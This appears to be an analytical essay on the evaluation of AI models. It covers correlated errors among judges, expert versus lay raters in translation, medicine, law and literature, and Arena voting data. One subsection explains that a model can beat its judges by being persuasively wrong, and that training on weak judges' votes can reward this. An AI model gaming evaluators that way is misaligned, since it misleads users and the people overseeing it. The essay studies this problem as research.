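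Crowds with the same average accuracy can make different kinds of error. Two large crowds might vote on every question in the worked example, each with an average q of 0.6. In the first, every member has a 60% chance of being right on every question, so the majority is nearly always right and the new model's win rate is 65%, the same as with a perfect judge. In the second, members have a 70% chance of being right on four-fifths of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, where a popular misconception misleads them. Their majority is right on 80% of the questions, so the new model's win rate is 59%. Even a perfect new model would reach only 62%, and adding members wouldn't change these results. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that, with an unlimited number of voters, the majority is wrong exactly as often as shared causes push each voter's accuracy below one half.

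Neither crowd can correct its members' mistakes unless many people vote on the same pair of answers. That rarely happens on Arena, where Lee notes that repeated prompts are negligible. Pooling thousands of single votes on different questions makes the estimate of 53% more precise for both crowds. This would show that the new model is ahead, but not by how much.

A common way to express the effect of shared errors is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, a panel of n judges is worth

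n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, in terms of how much its average vote varies. This number can't exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, *Odds Law* notes, a thousand members are worth about ten.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. In the main test, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

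More accurate AI judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91–93% of the time, the correlation was 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was still more accurate than that of the small models, so the correlation is a reason to give their agreement less weight, not to prefer less accurate judges. The correlation also affects significance tests. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, counting every judge's vote as a separate observation gave a statistically significant winner, while counting each pair of answers once did not.

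People seem to be more independent than AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same tasks were equivalent to between four and six independent ones. But this estimate probably overstates how independent people are, because the majority of the same human labels defined the right answer. If most of the 100 people made the same mistake, the test would have counted it as correct.

Even a very small correlation between votes matters when the margin is small. At a correlation of just 0.001, the votes can't provide more information than 1,000 independent votes would, however many are collected. The perfect judge's test would need about 132 votes instead of 117. The weaker judge's test needs the equivalent of 2,922 independent votes, so it could never reach its 90% target. Lee found almost no correlation among Arena votes on the same prompt, but that check can't detect an error that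 voters share across many different prompts, such as a preference for confident answers.

### When the judge's accuracy changes

The formula treats q as a fixed property of the judge, but q also depends on the question, the mistakes in the answers and the judge's tools. A layperson who can run a program or look up a charity's dietary advice has a higher q, and therefore a higher ceiling, than the same person without those checks.

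Judges probably become less accurate as questions get harder and the remaining errors get subtler, though the evidence is mostly indirect. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026), human evaluators answered fewer hard multiple-choice questions correctly than easy ones, but answering a question isn't the same as judging someone else's answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that both people and AI models had the most trouble with omissions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), an AI model's ability to reject wrong answers to trivia questions depended on how plausible those answers were. If a larger share of better models' mistakes are plausible, q will fall as models improve.

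This could make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose three successive models answer correctly 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate when comparing the first two models, because the first model's errors are often obvious, but only 60% accurate when comparing the second and third. The second model then beats the first in 59% of comparisons, a lead of 63 Elo points, and the third beats the second in 53%, a lead of 21. The models' accuracy rose by 30 percentage points each time, but the measured lead shrank by two-thirds.

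A weak judge can also overstate progress. The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever model is right. Let q_new be the judge's accuracy when only the new model is right, and q_old the accuracy when only the old one is:

win rate = 1/2 + x(q_new − 1/2) − y(q_old − 1/2)

In the worked example, x is 36% and y is 6%. If q_new stays at 0.6 but the new model's rare mistakes are so convincing that the judge recognises the old model's correct answer only 20% of the time, the new model's win rate rises from 53% to 55.4%. This is higher than the 54% a perfect model would get, because the new model's convincing wrong answers beat the old model's correct ones 80% of the time, whereas correct answers would win only half the time. The judge ceiling therefore limits the win rate a model can reach by being right, but a model can exceed it by being persuasively wrong, and training on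 such judges' votes can encourage this.

Judges also differ in accuracy, and an average can hide this. A pool with q = 0.6 might consist entirely of people who are right 60% of the time, or of one-fifth experts who are always right and four-fifths laypeople who guess. Either pool would give the new model 53% of the votes, but in the second, the experts alone would give it 65% and the laypeople 50%. A researcher who knew which voters were experts would need 117 expert votes, or about 585 votes in total, to detect a lead that takes 2,922 votes to detect when all votes count equally.

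## Experts and laypeople judging the same answers

If the arithmetic in the previous section is roughly right, laypeople should report a smaller gap than experts do between the same two AI systems. The most direct test is to have both groups compare the two systems. Comparing AI work with human work is less direct, because human and AI text can differ in ways that have little to do with progress in AI, but it can still show which differences each group notices.

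### The dispute over human parity in translation

Machine translation researchers argued about weak judges years before most people had used a chatbot. In 2018, Microsoft claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Its paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defines "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to human and machine translations. Under this definition, parity depends on the judges as well as the system, because scores from judges who are guessing will usually show no significant difference.

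Microsoft's judges were bilingual crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and they scored single sentences in random order. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three non-experts, who were bilingual researchers in language technology without translation qualifications. Everyone ranked three English versions of each Chinese sentence: one by a professional translator, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google Translate. They could also see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings, in which only the gaps matter. These are the ratings for the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese:

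| Translation | Professional translators | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

Both groups ranked the three translations in the same order. The gap between the two AI systems was about 69% as large for the non-experts as for the translators (3.21 points against 4.66). The gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was only 37% as large (0.38 against 1.05), and the non-experts' preference for the human version was not statistically significant. Google's translations were by far the worst of the three, so their errors were probably easier to notice. This fits the suggestion that judges become less accurate as the remaining errors get subtler.

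Five people are a small sample, and they differed in more than expertise. All three non-experts were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two translators was a native English speaker. Machine translations tend to follow the source more literally, which may bother a native Chinese speaker less.

The parity claim had a problem with its test sentences as well as its weak judges. About half of Microsoft's Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On those sentences, Toral and colleagues' judges rated Microsoft's system slightly above the human translator, though not significantly so. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers and found that, on the sentences originally written in Chinese, they had scored the human translations about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. This difference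 was statistically significant when those sentences were analysed alone. The crowd workers had therefore seen some of the difference, but including the translated sentences had hidden it.

Showing judges one sentence at a time hid errors too. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose blindly between the human and Microsoft translations, and to say which expressed the meaning of the Chinese better. On single sentences, the human translation had a win rate of 46%, which was not significantly different from a tie. On whole news articles, its win rate was 57.5%, a significant preference. In one article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system used three different names. A judge who reads one sentence at a time can't notice that inconsistency, however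 experienced they are. (The single-sentence result comes from only two translators, because the researchers excluded others who had seen the same text in both forms.)

Läubli and colleagues also recruited professionals who saw only the English, so they couldn't check the meaning, and asked them to choose the text that read better. Even on single sentences, these judges preferred the human translation in 62% of the votes that weren't ties. In this case, judging fluency identified the human translation more often than comparing the texts with the source did.

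*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) discusses two earlier studies that found crowd workers good enough, because their ratings, after averaging or quality control, closely matched those of "experts". But those experts developed translation systems and were usually not translators, and the systems being judged were older and less fluent. The crowd workers may well have been adequate judges of those systems and become inadequate as translation improved.

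### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger comparison at Google. They took news translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation, which runs an annual contest for research groups and companies. For each of two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English, they collected ratings of ten sets of translations, including two or three by people. Six professional translators per language pair rated the translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar), without knowing which system had produced each one. Crowd workers used the same scale, 276 for English–German and 70 for Chinese–English.

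The table gives average scores for three of the ten sets. "Best" and "weakest" follow the professionals' ranking, so both groups' scores refer to the same translations.

| Translation | English–German: professionals | English–German: crowd | Chinese–English: professionals | Chinese–English: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 5.16 | 5.31 | 4.34 | 5.09 |
| Best machine | 3.95 | 5.11 | 4.03 | 5.04 |
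| Weakest machine | 3.32 | 4.85 | 3.89 | 4.83 |

In English–German, crowd workers and professionals gave the best human translation almost the same score, but the crowd workers scored the best machine translation more than a point higher than the professionals did. The crowd workers were generous mainly to translations that the professionals considered worse, as one would expect if they had missed errors.

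Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professionals mark every error they could find, up to five per passage, and label each one as minor or major. In translations from English to German, machines lost 3.3 times as many points as human translators for inaccuracy, but only 2.1 times as many for lack of fluency. A German reader can notice clumsy German without looking at the English, but has to compare the two texts carefully to notice that a fluent sentence means the wrong thing.

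In the English–German scores, the professionals saw a gap of 0.63 points between the best and weakest AI systems, while the crowd workers saw a gap of 0.26. The two groups ranked the seven systems in the same order except for second and third place, so the crowd's ratings were still useful, though they understated the differences. If individual ratings vary equally in both groups, the crowd would need about six times as many ratings as the professionals to establish that the best system beats the weakest, and about 37 times as many to establish that the best human translation beats the best system.

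Chinese–English is an exception to the general pattern. The crowd workers saw a larger gap between the best and weakest machines than the professionals did, 0.21 points against 0.14. They also gave their highest score to a machine that the professionals ranked fifth of eight, placing it above both human translations. Some of this may be noise, because each passage received one crowd rating and three professional ratings. But both groups put the same two machines last, so the crowd's scores weren't random. The crowd workers may have been responding to real differences that the professionals considered less important.

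Crowd workers also seem to have favoured literal translations. One of the human English–German translations was a paraphrase in which linguists had changed as much of the wording and sentence structure as they could. Professionals rated it above every machine translation, but crowd workers rated it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer translations that are easy to compare with the source word by word. If they are right, literalness is a surface cue that favours machines over good human translators.

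For the contest's official Chinese–English ranking, the organisers had crowd workers compare each translation with an English reference translation instead of the Chinese original. A professional human translation came last of nine, and the ranking correlated negatively with the one from the professionals who marked errors. The crowd workers' lack of expertise can't explain all of these results, since they also had less information than the professionals.

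### Medical answers

Afolabi and colleagues' study, in which five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions, compares chatbots with each other, so it tests the claim directly. The models were ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have since been succeeded by newer ones. The average scores on a five-point scale were:

| Judges | Quality | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
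|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians | Appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians | Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Physicians | Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Laypeople | Ease of acting on the advice | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
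| Laypeople | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Averaged over all three qualities, the laypeople's scores for the models were close, at 4.06, 3.94 and 3.89, because two clear differences nearly cancelled out. The laypeople found ChatGPT's advice the easiest to act on, in agreement with the physicians' ranking, but the hardest to understand. A patient who weighs both equally might reasonably rate the models about the same, even after noticing that their answers are quite different.

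Only the trust scores were nearly the same for all three models. The instructions defined trustworthiness with the question "Does it sound reliable and believable?", which concerns how an answer reads. All three write fluently, so similar scores were perhaps to be expected. The physicians saw almost no difference in logical consistency, which is probably the quality on their list that requires the least medical knowledge. Their scores differed on accuracy, completeness, urgency and harm.

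Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether laypeople trusted answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. For Gemini they did to some extent, with a correlation of 0.47 across the 30 questions. The correlations for Claude (0.12) and ChatGPT (0.03) were not distinguishable from zero. Lay trust correlated somewhat better with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency, at 0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Gemini. With only 30 questions per model and 45 correlations in all, a couple of these results could easily have arisen by chance.

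The two groups used different criteria, so the contrast between them may partly reflect what they were asked. Both groups were also very small and unusual. The laypeople averaged about 25 years old, and all were university students or graduates. The physicians were mostly residents (doctors still in specialist training) from fields such as dermatology and radiology, so many of the questions were probably outside their specialty. The researchers capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its score for completeness. They describe the two groups as generally aligned, but note that the physicians distinguished more between the models. The scores support that description as well as they support the claim that laypeople cannot recognize quality.

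*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) tested lay trust more directly, by sorting AI answers into more and less accurate ones. Participants gave the accurate AI answers an average trust score of 4.26, the inaccurate ones 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85. The scores for completeness and satisfaction followed the same order, at 4.03, 3.77 and 3.55. The accurate answers scored only 0.20 points higher on trust than the inaccurate ones, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings. The inaccurate AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' answers on either measure. Participants' trust may have responded weakly to accuracy, but something else about the AI answers seems to have mattered at least as much.

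### Legal advice

Evidence about law is weaker, because the main experiment had no expert judges. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) recruited 288 laypeople in the UK for three experiments with advice on 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. For each question, ChatGPT-4o wrote one answer and a lawyer specialising in the field wrote the other. Participants read one of the two and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on it.

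When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they gave ChatGPT's answers an average score of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment with new participants, the gap was smaller, at 7.08 to 6.82. When participants knew the source, the difference was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, participants tried to identify the source and did only slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would have judged the lawyer's more likely to be written by a lawyer 59% of the time.

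This study compares AI with human work, so it tests the claim only indirectly. Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was correct, so the result doesn't show that participants preferred worse advice. But some of their examples show how hard the choice was. One person asked about a council that had rejected their metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited two planning laws and advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Both answers sound like legal advice, but they lead to very different decisions. Another user misnamed a traffic law, and ChatGPT repeated the name as if the law existed. The lawyer worked out which law the user probably meant.

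Laypeople preferred ChatGPT's answers even though they were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, so a simple taste for longer answers can't explain the preference. ChatGPT's text was also harder to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality or responded to ChatGPT's confidence, since lawyers tend to hedge. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

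*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the problem is worst for people who represent themselves in court, because they are more likely to describe their case in a way that leads a model to make mistakes and less able to recognise those mistakes. The paper doesn't measure this, but the fence and traffic examples are consistent with it.

Legal experts can be briefly misled as well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies candidates for Poland's National Board of Appeal. None of the systems produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, and some cited laws that don't exist. Yet at first glance the texts looked valid even to the expert jury, whose expertise helped them find the errors once they read closely. An expert who skims may be little better than a layperson, so a comparison between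 the groups should also record how long each spends on an answer.

### Literary writing

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked experts and laypeople the same questions about the same literary passages. The 28 experts had trained in leading American creative writing programmes, and the 516 laypeople were college-educated. They compared pairs of short passages, one by an AI model and one by a trained writer, both imitating a famous author such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. Without knowing which was which, they chose the passage that was closer to the author's style and the one that was better written. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

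The AI passages came from two methods. In one, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received instructions and examples of the author's work. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means they trained it further, on the author's complete works. The published odds ratios imply these win rates for AI against the human writers:

| Method and question | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
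| Instructions and examples: style | 29% | 51% |
| Instructions and examples: quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning: style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning: quality | 58% | 70% |

Both AI methods were compared with trained human writers, so the change in AI's win rate from the first method to the second is an indirect comparison between two AI systems. On quality, the win rate rose by 31 percentage points with the expert readers and by 13 with the general readers. On style, it rose by about 45 and 30 points. The general readers already preferred AI on quality with the first method, and their preference grew modestly with the second. With the expert readers, AI lost nearly three-quarters of its comparisons using the first method but won most of them using the second. The comparison isn't exact, because the fine-tuned passages covered only 30 of the 50 authors and came from one of the three models.

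The general readers, at 51% on style, seem not to have seen the difference. They agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce (kappa 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the experts). Many of them may not have known the authors' work well enough to judge an imitation. Guessing alone can't explain their 57% on quality, because random choices from so many people would have averaged much closer to 50%. As a group, they had a weak but real preference for the AI passages that the experts disliked.

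Chakrabarty and colleagues found that an automatic detector identified 97% of the passages written from instructions as AI-generated, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Among the passages written from instructions, experts were much less likely to choose those with higher detector scores. General readers showed no such aversion. Clichés and other measurable habits of style explained about 16% of the experts' reaction, and most of the rest is unexplained. The general readers may not have noticed these habits, or may have noticed and not cared.

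The expert readers aren't neutral judges either. They wrote the human passages, and although none of them rated their own, they had learned to write in similar programmes and may have readily recognised and rewarded what those programmes teach. But loyalty to human writing can't have been their main motive, because they preferred the fine-tuned AI on both questions.

### Whether experts see more or want something else

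The table compares the gaps that experts and laypeople saw in the studies that used both. The units differ between studies, so only the last column can be compared across rows. The figures for Chakrabarty and colleagues are percentage-point changes in AI's win rate against human writers.

| Study | Comparison | Type | Experts' gap | Non-experts' gap | Non-experts' gap as a share of experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
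| Toral and colleagues | Microsoft and Google | AI–AI | 4.66 | 3.21 | 69% |
| Toral and colleagues | Human and Microsoft | AI–human | 1.05 | 0.38 | 37% |
| Freitag and colleagues, English–German | Best and weakest machine | AI–AI | 0.63 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Freitag and colleagues, English–German | Best human and best machine | AI–human | 1.21 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Freitag and colleagues, Chinese–English | Best and weakest machine | AI–AI | 0.14 | 0.21 | 150% |
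| Freitag and colleagues, Chinese–English | Best human and best machine | AI–human | 0.31 | 0.05 | 16% |
| Afolabi and colleagues | ChatGPT and Gemini | AI–AI | 0.54 (accuracy) | 0.15 (trust) | Different questions |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, style | Instructed and fine-tuned AI | Indirect AI–AI | 45.5 | 29.6 | 65% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, quality | Instructed and fine-tuned AI | Indirect AI–AI | 31.3 | 12.6 | 40% |

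When comparing AI systems, non-experts usually saw a smaller gap than experts did, but they rarely reversed it. Even in Chinese–English translation, where the crowd and the professionals disagreed about the best machine, they agreed about the worst ones. The clearest reversals involved human work. For example, the crowd rated the human paraphrase below the output of two machines, and general readers rated human prose below AI prose. There is fairly good evidence that laypeople underestimate the improvement from one model to the next, but little evidence that they would prefer the older model.

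In all three sets of translation ratings, non-experts saw a smaller share of the gap between a human translator and a good machine than of the gap between a good machine and a worse one. If a future machine translated as well as the human, non-experts would notice much less of that improvement than they noticed of earlier ones. The comparison is imperfect because human translators write more freely than machines do, and crowd workers seem to dislike free translation. A test of the judge ceiling would also need to follow the same judges through several generations of models, which these studies don't do.

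The best evidence that experts see more than laypeople comes from translation. Both groups in Freitag and colleagues' study used a scale that defined quality as correct meaning and grammar, which left limited room for differences in taste. The groups nearly agreed about the best human translation into German but disagreed about the machine translations. The professionals who marked errors also identified the specific words they considered wrong, so anyone who knows both languages can check their judgments. The evidence from medicine is suggestive, since physicians distinguished between the models on qualities that take medical knowledge to judge, but laypeople never rated those qualities.

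It is much harder to call general readers mistaken about literature. The experts probably did see more when judging whether a passage resembles Atwood, because that question has something like a correct answer, but how well a passage is written depends partly on what the reader enjoys. The experts' stronger agreement with each other could mean that they perceived the same thing or that they had learned the same taste. (Experts in many fields also disagree among themselves.) A publisher selling books to the general public would have good reason to go by those readers' preferences.

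Laypeople's judgments aren't always worse than experts'. The beginner in the drug-treatment study chose the same answers as the expert almost every time. Public voters and experts also tend to favour the same models on Chatbot Arena, even where they disagree about how far ahead those models are.

Of all these studies, Läubli and colleagues' experiment came closest to separating missed errors from different priorities, although its judges were all professionals. When the judges saw the whole article instead of a single sentence, the human translation's win rate rose from 46% to 57.5%. The translators' standards presumably stayed the same, so the rise was probably due to errors they could see only with the whole article.

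## What public voting shows about perceived progress

The studies of experts and laypeople used small groups of judges and answers that researchers had selected. Arena's votes are a large record of how much progress the public notices. They are harder to interpret than the studies' results, because voters ask their own questions and almost every vote compares a different pair of answers.

### Who votes, and on what

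Arena's voters don't have to know anything about the subject of a question. Chiang and colleagues report that about 90,000 people had voted by January 2024, fewer than three times each on average, and that 77% of the conversations were in English. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Local AI Master's count for the same month was 6.8 million votes, which may leave out votes on images, video and other products.

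*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about software development or AI, which suggests that many of the voters were programmers. They were probably decent judges of those answers, since they could often run the code. The other prompts ranged from fiction and shopping to law and medicine.

More than 1,000 prompts were just a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset, even though the two replies were often almost the same. Jung and colleagues think many of the choices on greetings were arbitrary. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", which had become a popular trick question for models. Any voter can check that answer by counting. Neither kind of prompt reveals much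 about how people judge answers they could not have written, but both affect the ratings.

### Agreement between voters and fact-checkers

The two Berkeley graduate students who fact-checked a sample of Arena answers relabelled 160 randomly chosen comparisons for Chiang and colleagues. GPT-4-Turbo had faced either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo, both much weaker models. The table shows how often each pair of judges gave the same verdict:

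| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voters and student 1 | Voters and student 2 | Student 1 and student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the votes are of decent quality. They say most of the disagreement between the students came from prompts with no single correct answer. Voters agreed with the students somewhat less than the students agreed with each other, which they attribute mainly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Almost all of that gap comes from the comparison with Llama. In the other comparison, voters agreed with the second student more often than the first student did.

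High agreement is hard to avoid when one model is far better than the other. If two people chose GPT-4-Turbo as often as the voters and the first student did in the Llama comparison, but without reading the answers, they would still agree about 75% of the time, slightly more than the 72.8% that Chiang and colleagues observed. For the other figures in the table, the same calculation gives between 67% and 79%, 4 to 12 points below the actual agreement. Counting ties, which this calculation ignores, would lower the chance figures somewhat. The agreement rates are therefore weak evidence of how well voters judged any particular pair of answers.

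The win rates are more informative. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo was 76.3% among voters, and 82.5% and 89.4% among the students. The voters' preference margin was about 73% of the students' average margin in this comparison and about 82% in the comparison with Llama. So voters noticed most of the difference between a strong model and two weak ones. They might notice much less of the difference between two strong models, just as non-experts in the translation studies missed more of the difference when both translations were good.

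### Expert prompts on Arena

In November 2025, LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking limited to what it describes as the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, published the following month, compares this ranking with the general one for 139 models, after adjusting for style. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, were practically tied on general prompts but far apart on expert ones:

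| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Expected win rate for Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1460 | 1465 | 49% |
| Expert | 1545 | 1440 | 65% |

LMArena attributes the wider differences on expert prompts to experts' higher standards, but the prompts could also explain them, because both the prompts and the voters changed. A specialist's question about a rare drug interaction may expose weaknesses that a request for a birthday poem doesn't, and a layperson shown the two answers to that question might have preferred Opus just as often.

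Better judges alone can't easily explain the change. In the formula for the win rate, the judge's accuracy multiplies the real difference between the models. If Opus had been equally far ahead on both kinds of prompt, and general voters could recognise the better answer at all, they should still have given Opus a lead, though a smaller one. Instead, Grok was very slightly ahead. Either Opus had little real advantage on general prompts, or general voters were close to guessing, or they liked something about Grok's answers that made up for its mistakes. The style adjustment makes length and layout less likely reasons, but it doesn't remove every difference in tone.

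Expert prompts also don't consistently widen the gap between old and new models, but they did for OpenAI's. LMArena calculates an "expert advantage", which is positive when a model does better on expert prompts than its general rating suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4 models scored between −13 and −39, while its GPT-5 models and the reasoning models o3 and o4 scored between +14 and +35. The newer models' lead was therefore 27 to 74 points larger on expert prompts. This is what one would expect if ordinary voting understated progress.

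The pattern was different at Google and xAI. Gemini 3 Pro scored +9 and the older Gemini 2.5 models scored between +14 and +40, so any lead the new model had over them was smaller on expert prompts. Grok 4 scored +22 and its successor, Grok 4.1, scored −25. Perhaps some updates mainly improved qualities general users care about. The median advantage was +15 for models that reason at length before answering and −9 for other models, which suggests a model's type matters as well as its age.

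Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which appeared in Arena's October 2026 comparison of AI agents, so the scores above no longer describe the best available systems. Scores at the top of the general ranking have remained close. Local AI Master put the leading models of June 2026 within about 55 points of each other. The first would beat the last about 58% of the time, a difference that someone trying both on a few questions could easily miss. Models this close on general prompts can still differ widely on specialist work, as Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 did.

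### How often the votes are close

Lee measured how often Arena's voters come close to splitting evenly between two models. In six of the 34 pairs with at least 200 votes, excluding ties, the preference margin was 10 percentage points or less, meaning that the preferred model won no more than 60% of the time. Those six pairs were 17.6% of the total. Their median margin was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect reliably by the sample-size formula.

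Most of the comparisons weren't close. The median margin across all 34 pairs was 32.1 points, a win rate of about 82%. At that margin, a few dozen votes would have been enough to establish a winner. The share of close contests is uncertain because there were so few pairs, and a rough 95% interval for it runs from 8% to 34%.

Voters chose a tie more often when two models were close. The median tie rate was 21.1% among close pairs and 11.4% among all pairs. Some voters who chose a tie presumably recognised that they couldn't tell the answers apart, while others correctly saw that the answers were equally good.

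Close votes are common even when voters can test what they are judging, which counts against blaming them on the judge's ignorance alone. Lee looked at BigCodeArena, a site similar to Arena that runs the code each model writes and lets voters use the resulting program. The margin was 10 points or less in 27 of 66 pairs (41%), so these voters produced more close results than Arena's did. Close votes also occur with images, which people can judge without specialist knowledge. In a dataset of votes on AI-generated pictures, 14.2% of comparisons were close.

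The 41% is less reliable than the 17.6% because it includes pairs with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, a model with a true win rate of 70% will win between four and six of them about a third of the time, making the contest look close. An even contest will look lopsided about as often. Lee's description is also inconsistent, because he says the data cover ten models, which can form only 45 pairs, not 66.

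Lee notes that voters may also care about how readable, efficient or easy to maintain the code is, and judging those qualities takes some expertise. The models on BigCodeArena may also have been more alike than those on Arena. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a close vote as evidence that voters missed something.

### Other reasons why progress might seem slow

A small preference margin can result from a weak judge, a small real difference or several other causes. The vote count alone can't identify the cause, but the possible explanations make different predictions about what else researchers should find:

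| Explanation | Gap that experts would see in the same answers | Other prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Voters lack knowledge | Larger | Lay voters change their votes when they learn the missing facts |
| Requests are too easy | Equally small | The gap grows on harder prompts, whoever votes |
| Standards have risen | About the same | Voters reject unchanged models more often but rank them as before |
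| Voters have particular tastes | Different, if experts' tastes differ | Learning the facts doesn't change votes |
| Real gains are small | Equally small | Tests with known answers also show small gains |

**Easy requests.** Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4's win rate was 97% on programming games in Python, 67% on writing poetry and 53% on recommending movies. A change of judge can't explain these differences, though GPT-4-Turbo may be better at judging code than movie recommendations. A user who mostly asks for movie recommendations could try both models for weeks and reasonably conclude that they were equally good.

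Progress can feel slow, probably in large part because once a model handles someone's everyday requests well, a better model has little room to impress them, however much they know. Easy requests might account for the whole difference between the two rankings of Opus and Grok. But they can't explain why the Berkeley students saw a larger gap than voters did, because both groups judged the same answers.

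Well-chosen questions may also make differences easier to detect because preferences vary less from one question to the next. Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, and found that preferences between the same two models varied about a third less across questions on MT-Bench. He concludes that such tests produce larger margins, but his figures offer little support for this. The median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Arena, although these medians cover different sets of models.

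**Rising standards.** People may also notice less progress because they have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only fixed model versions, such as the dated releases of GPT-4, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site ran.

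When the same two unchanged models met, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both between May and October 2023 and between February and August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But voters who chose a winner in 2024 picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time throughout the year. (That proportion had fallen by several points during 2023, when far fewer people voted.)

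Harder prompts don't seem to be the reason, since the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single question. It also rose among models whose answers kept a stable length, which makes it less likely that companies had quietly changed how they ran those models. Changes to the website didn't account for the trend either.

Chen and colleagues then tracked individual voters by network address. Among 24,508 voters observed over at least a month, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month, so the trend didn't come only from harsher people joining the site. Newcomers' standards also rose, with each month's arrivals 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. Voters weren't harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests that standards rise gradually with experience.

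Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that the average model in August 2024 would have beaten the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Someone who only asked whether an answer was good enough might have noticed no progress, while someone who compared old and new answers would have seen a great deal. This is the strongest evidence in the voting data for a rival explanation of why progress feels slow.

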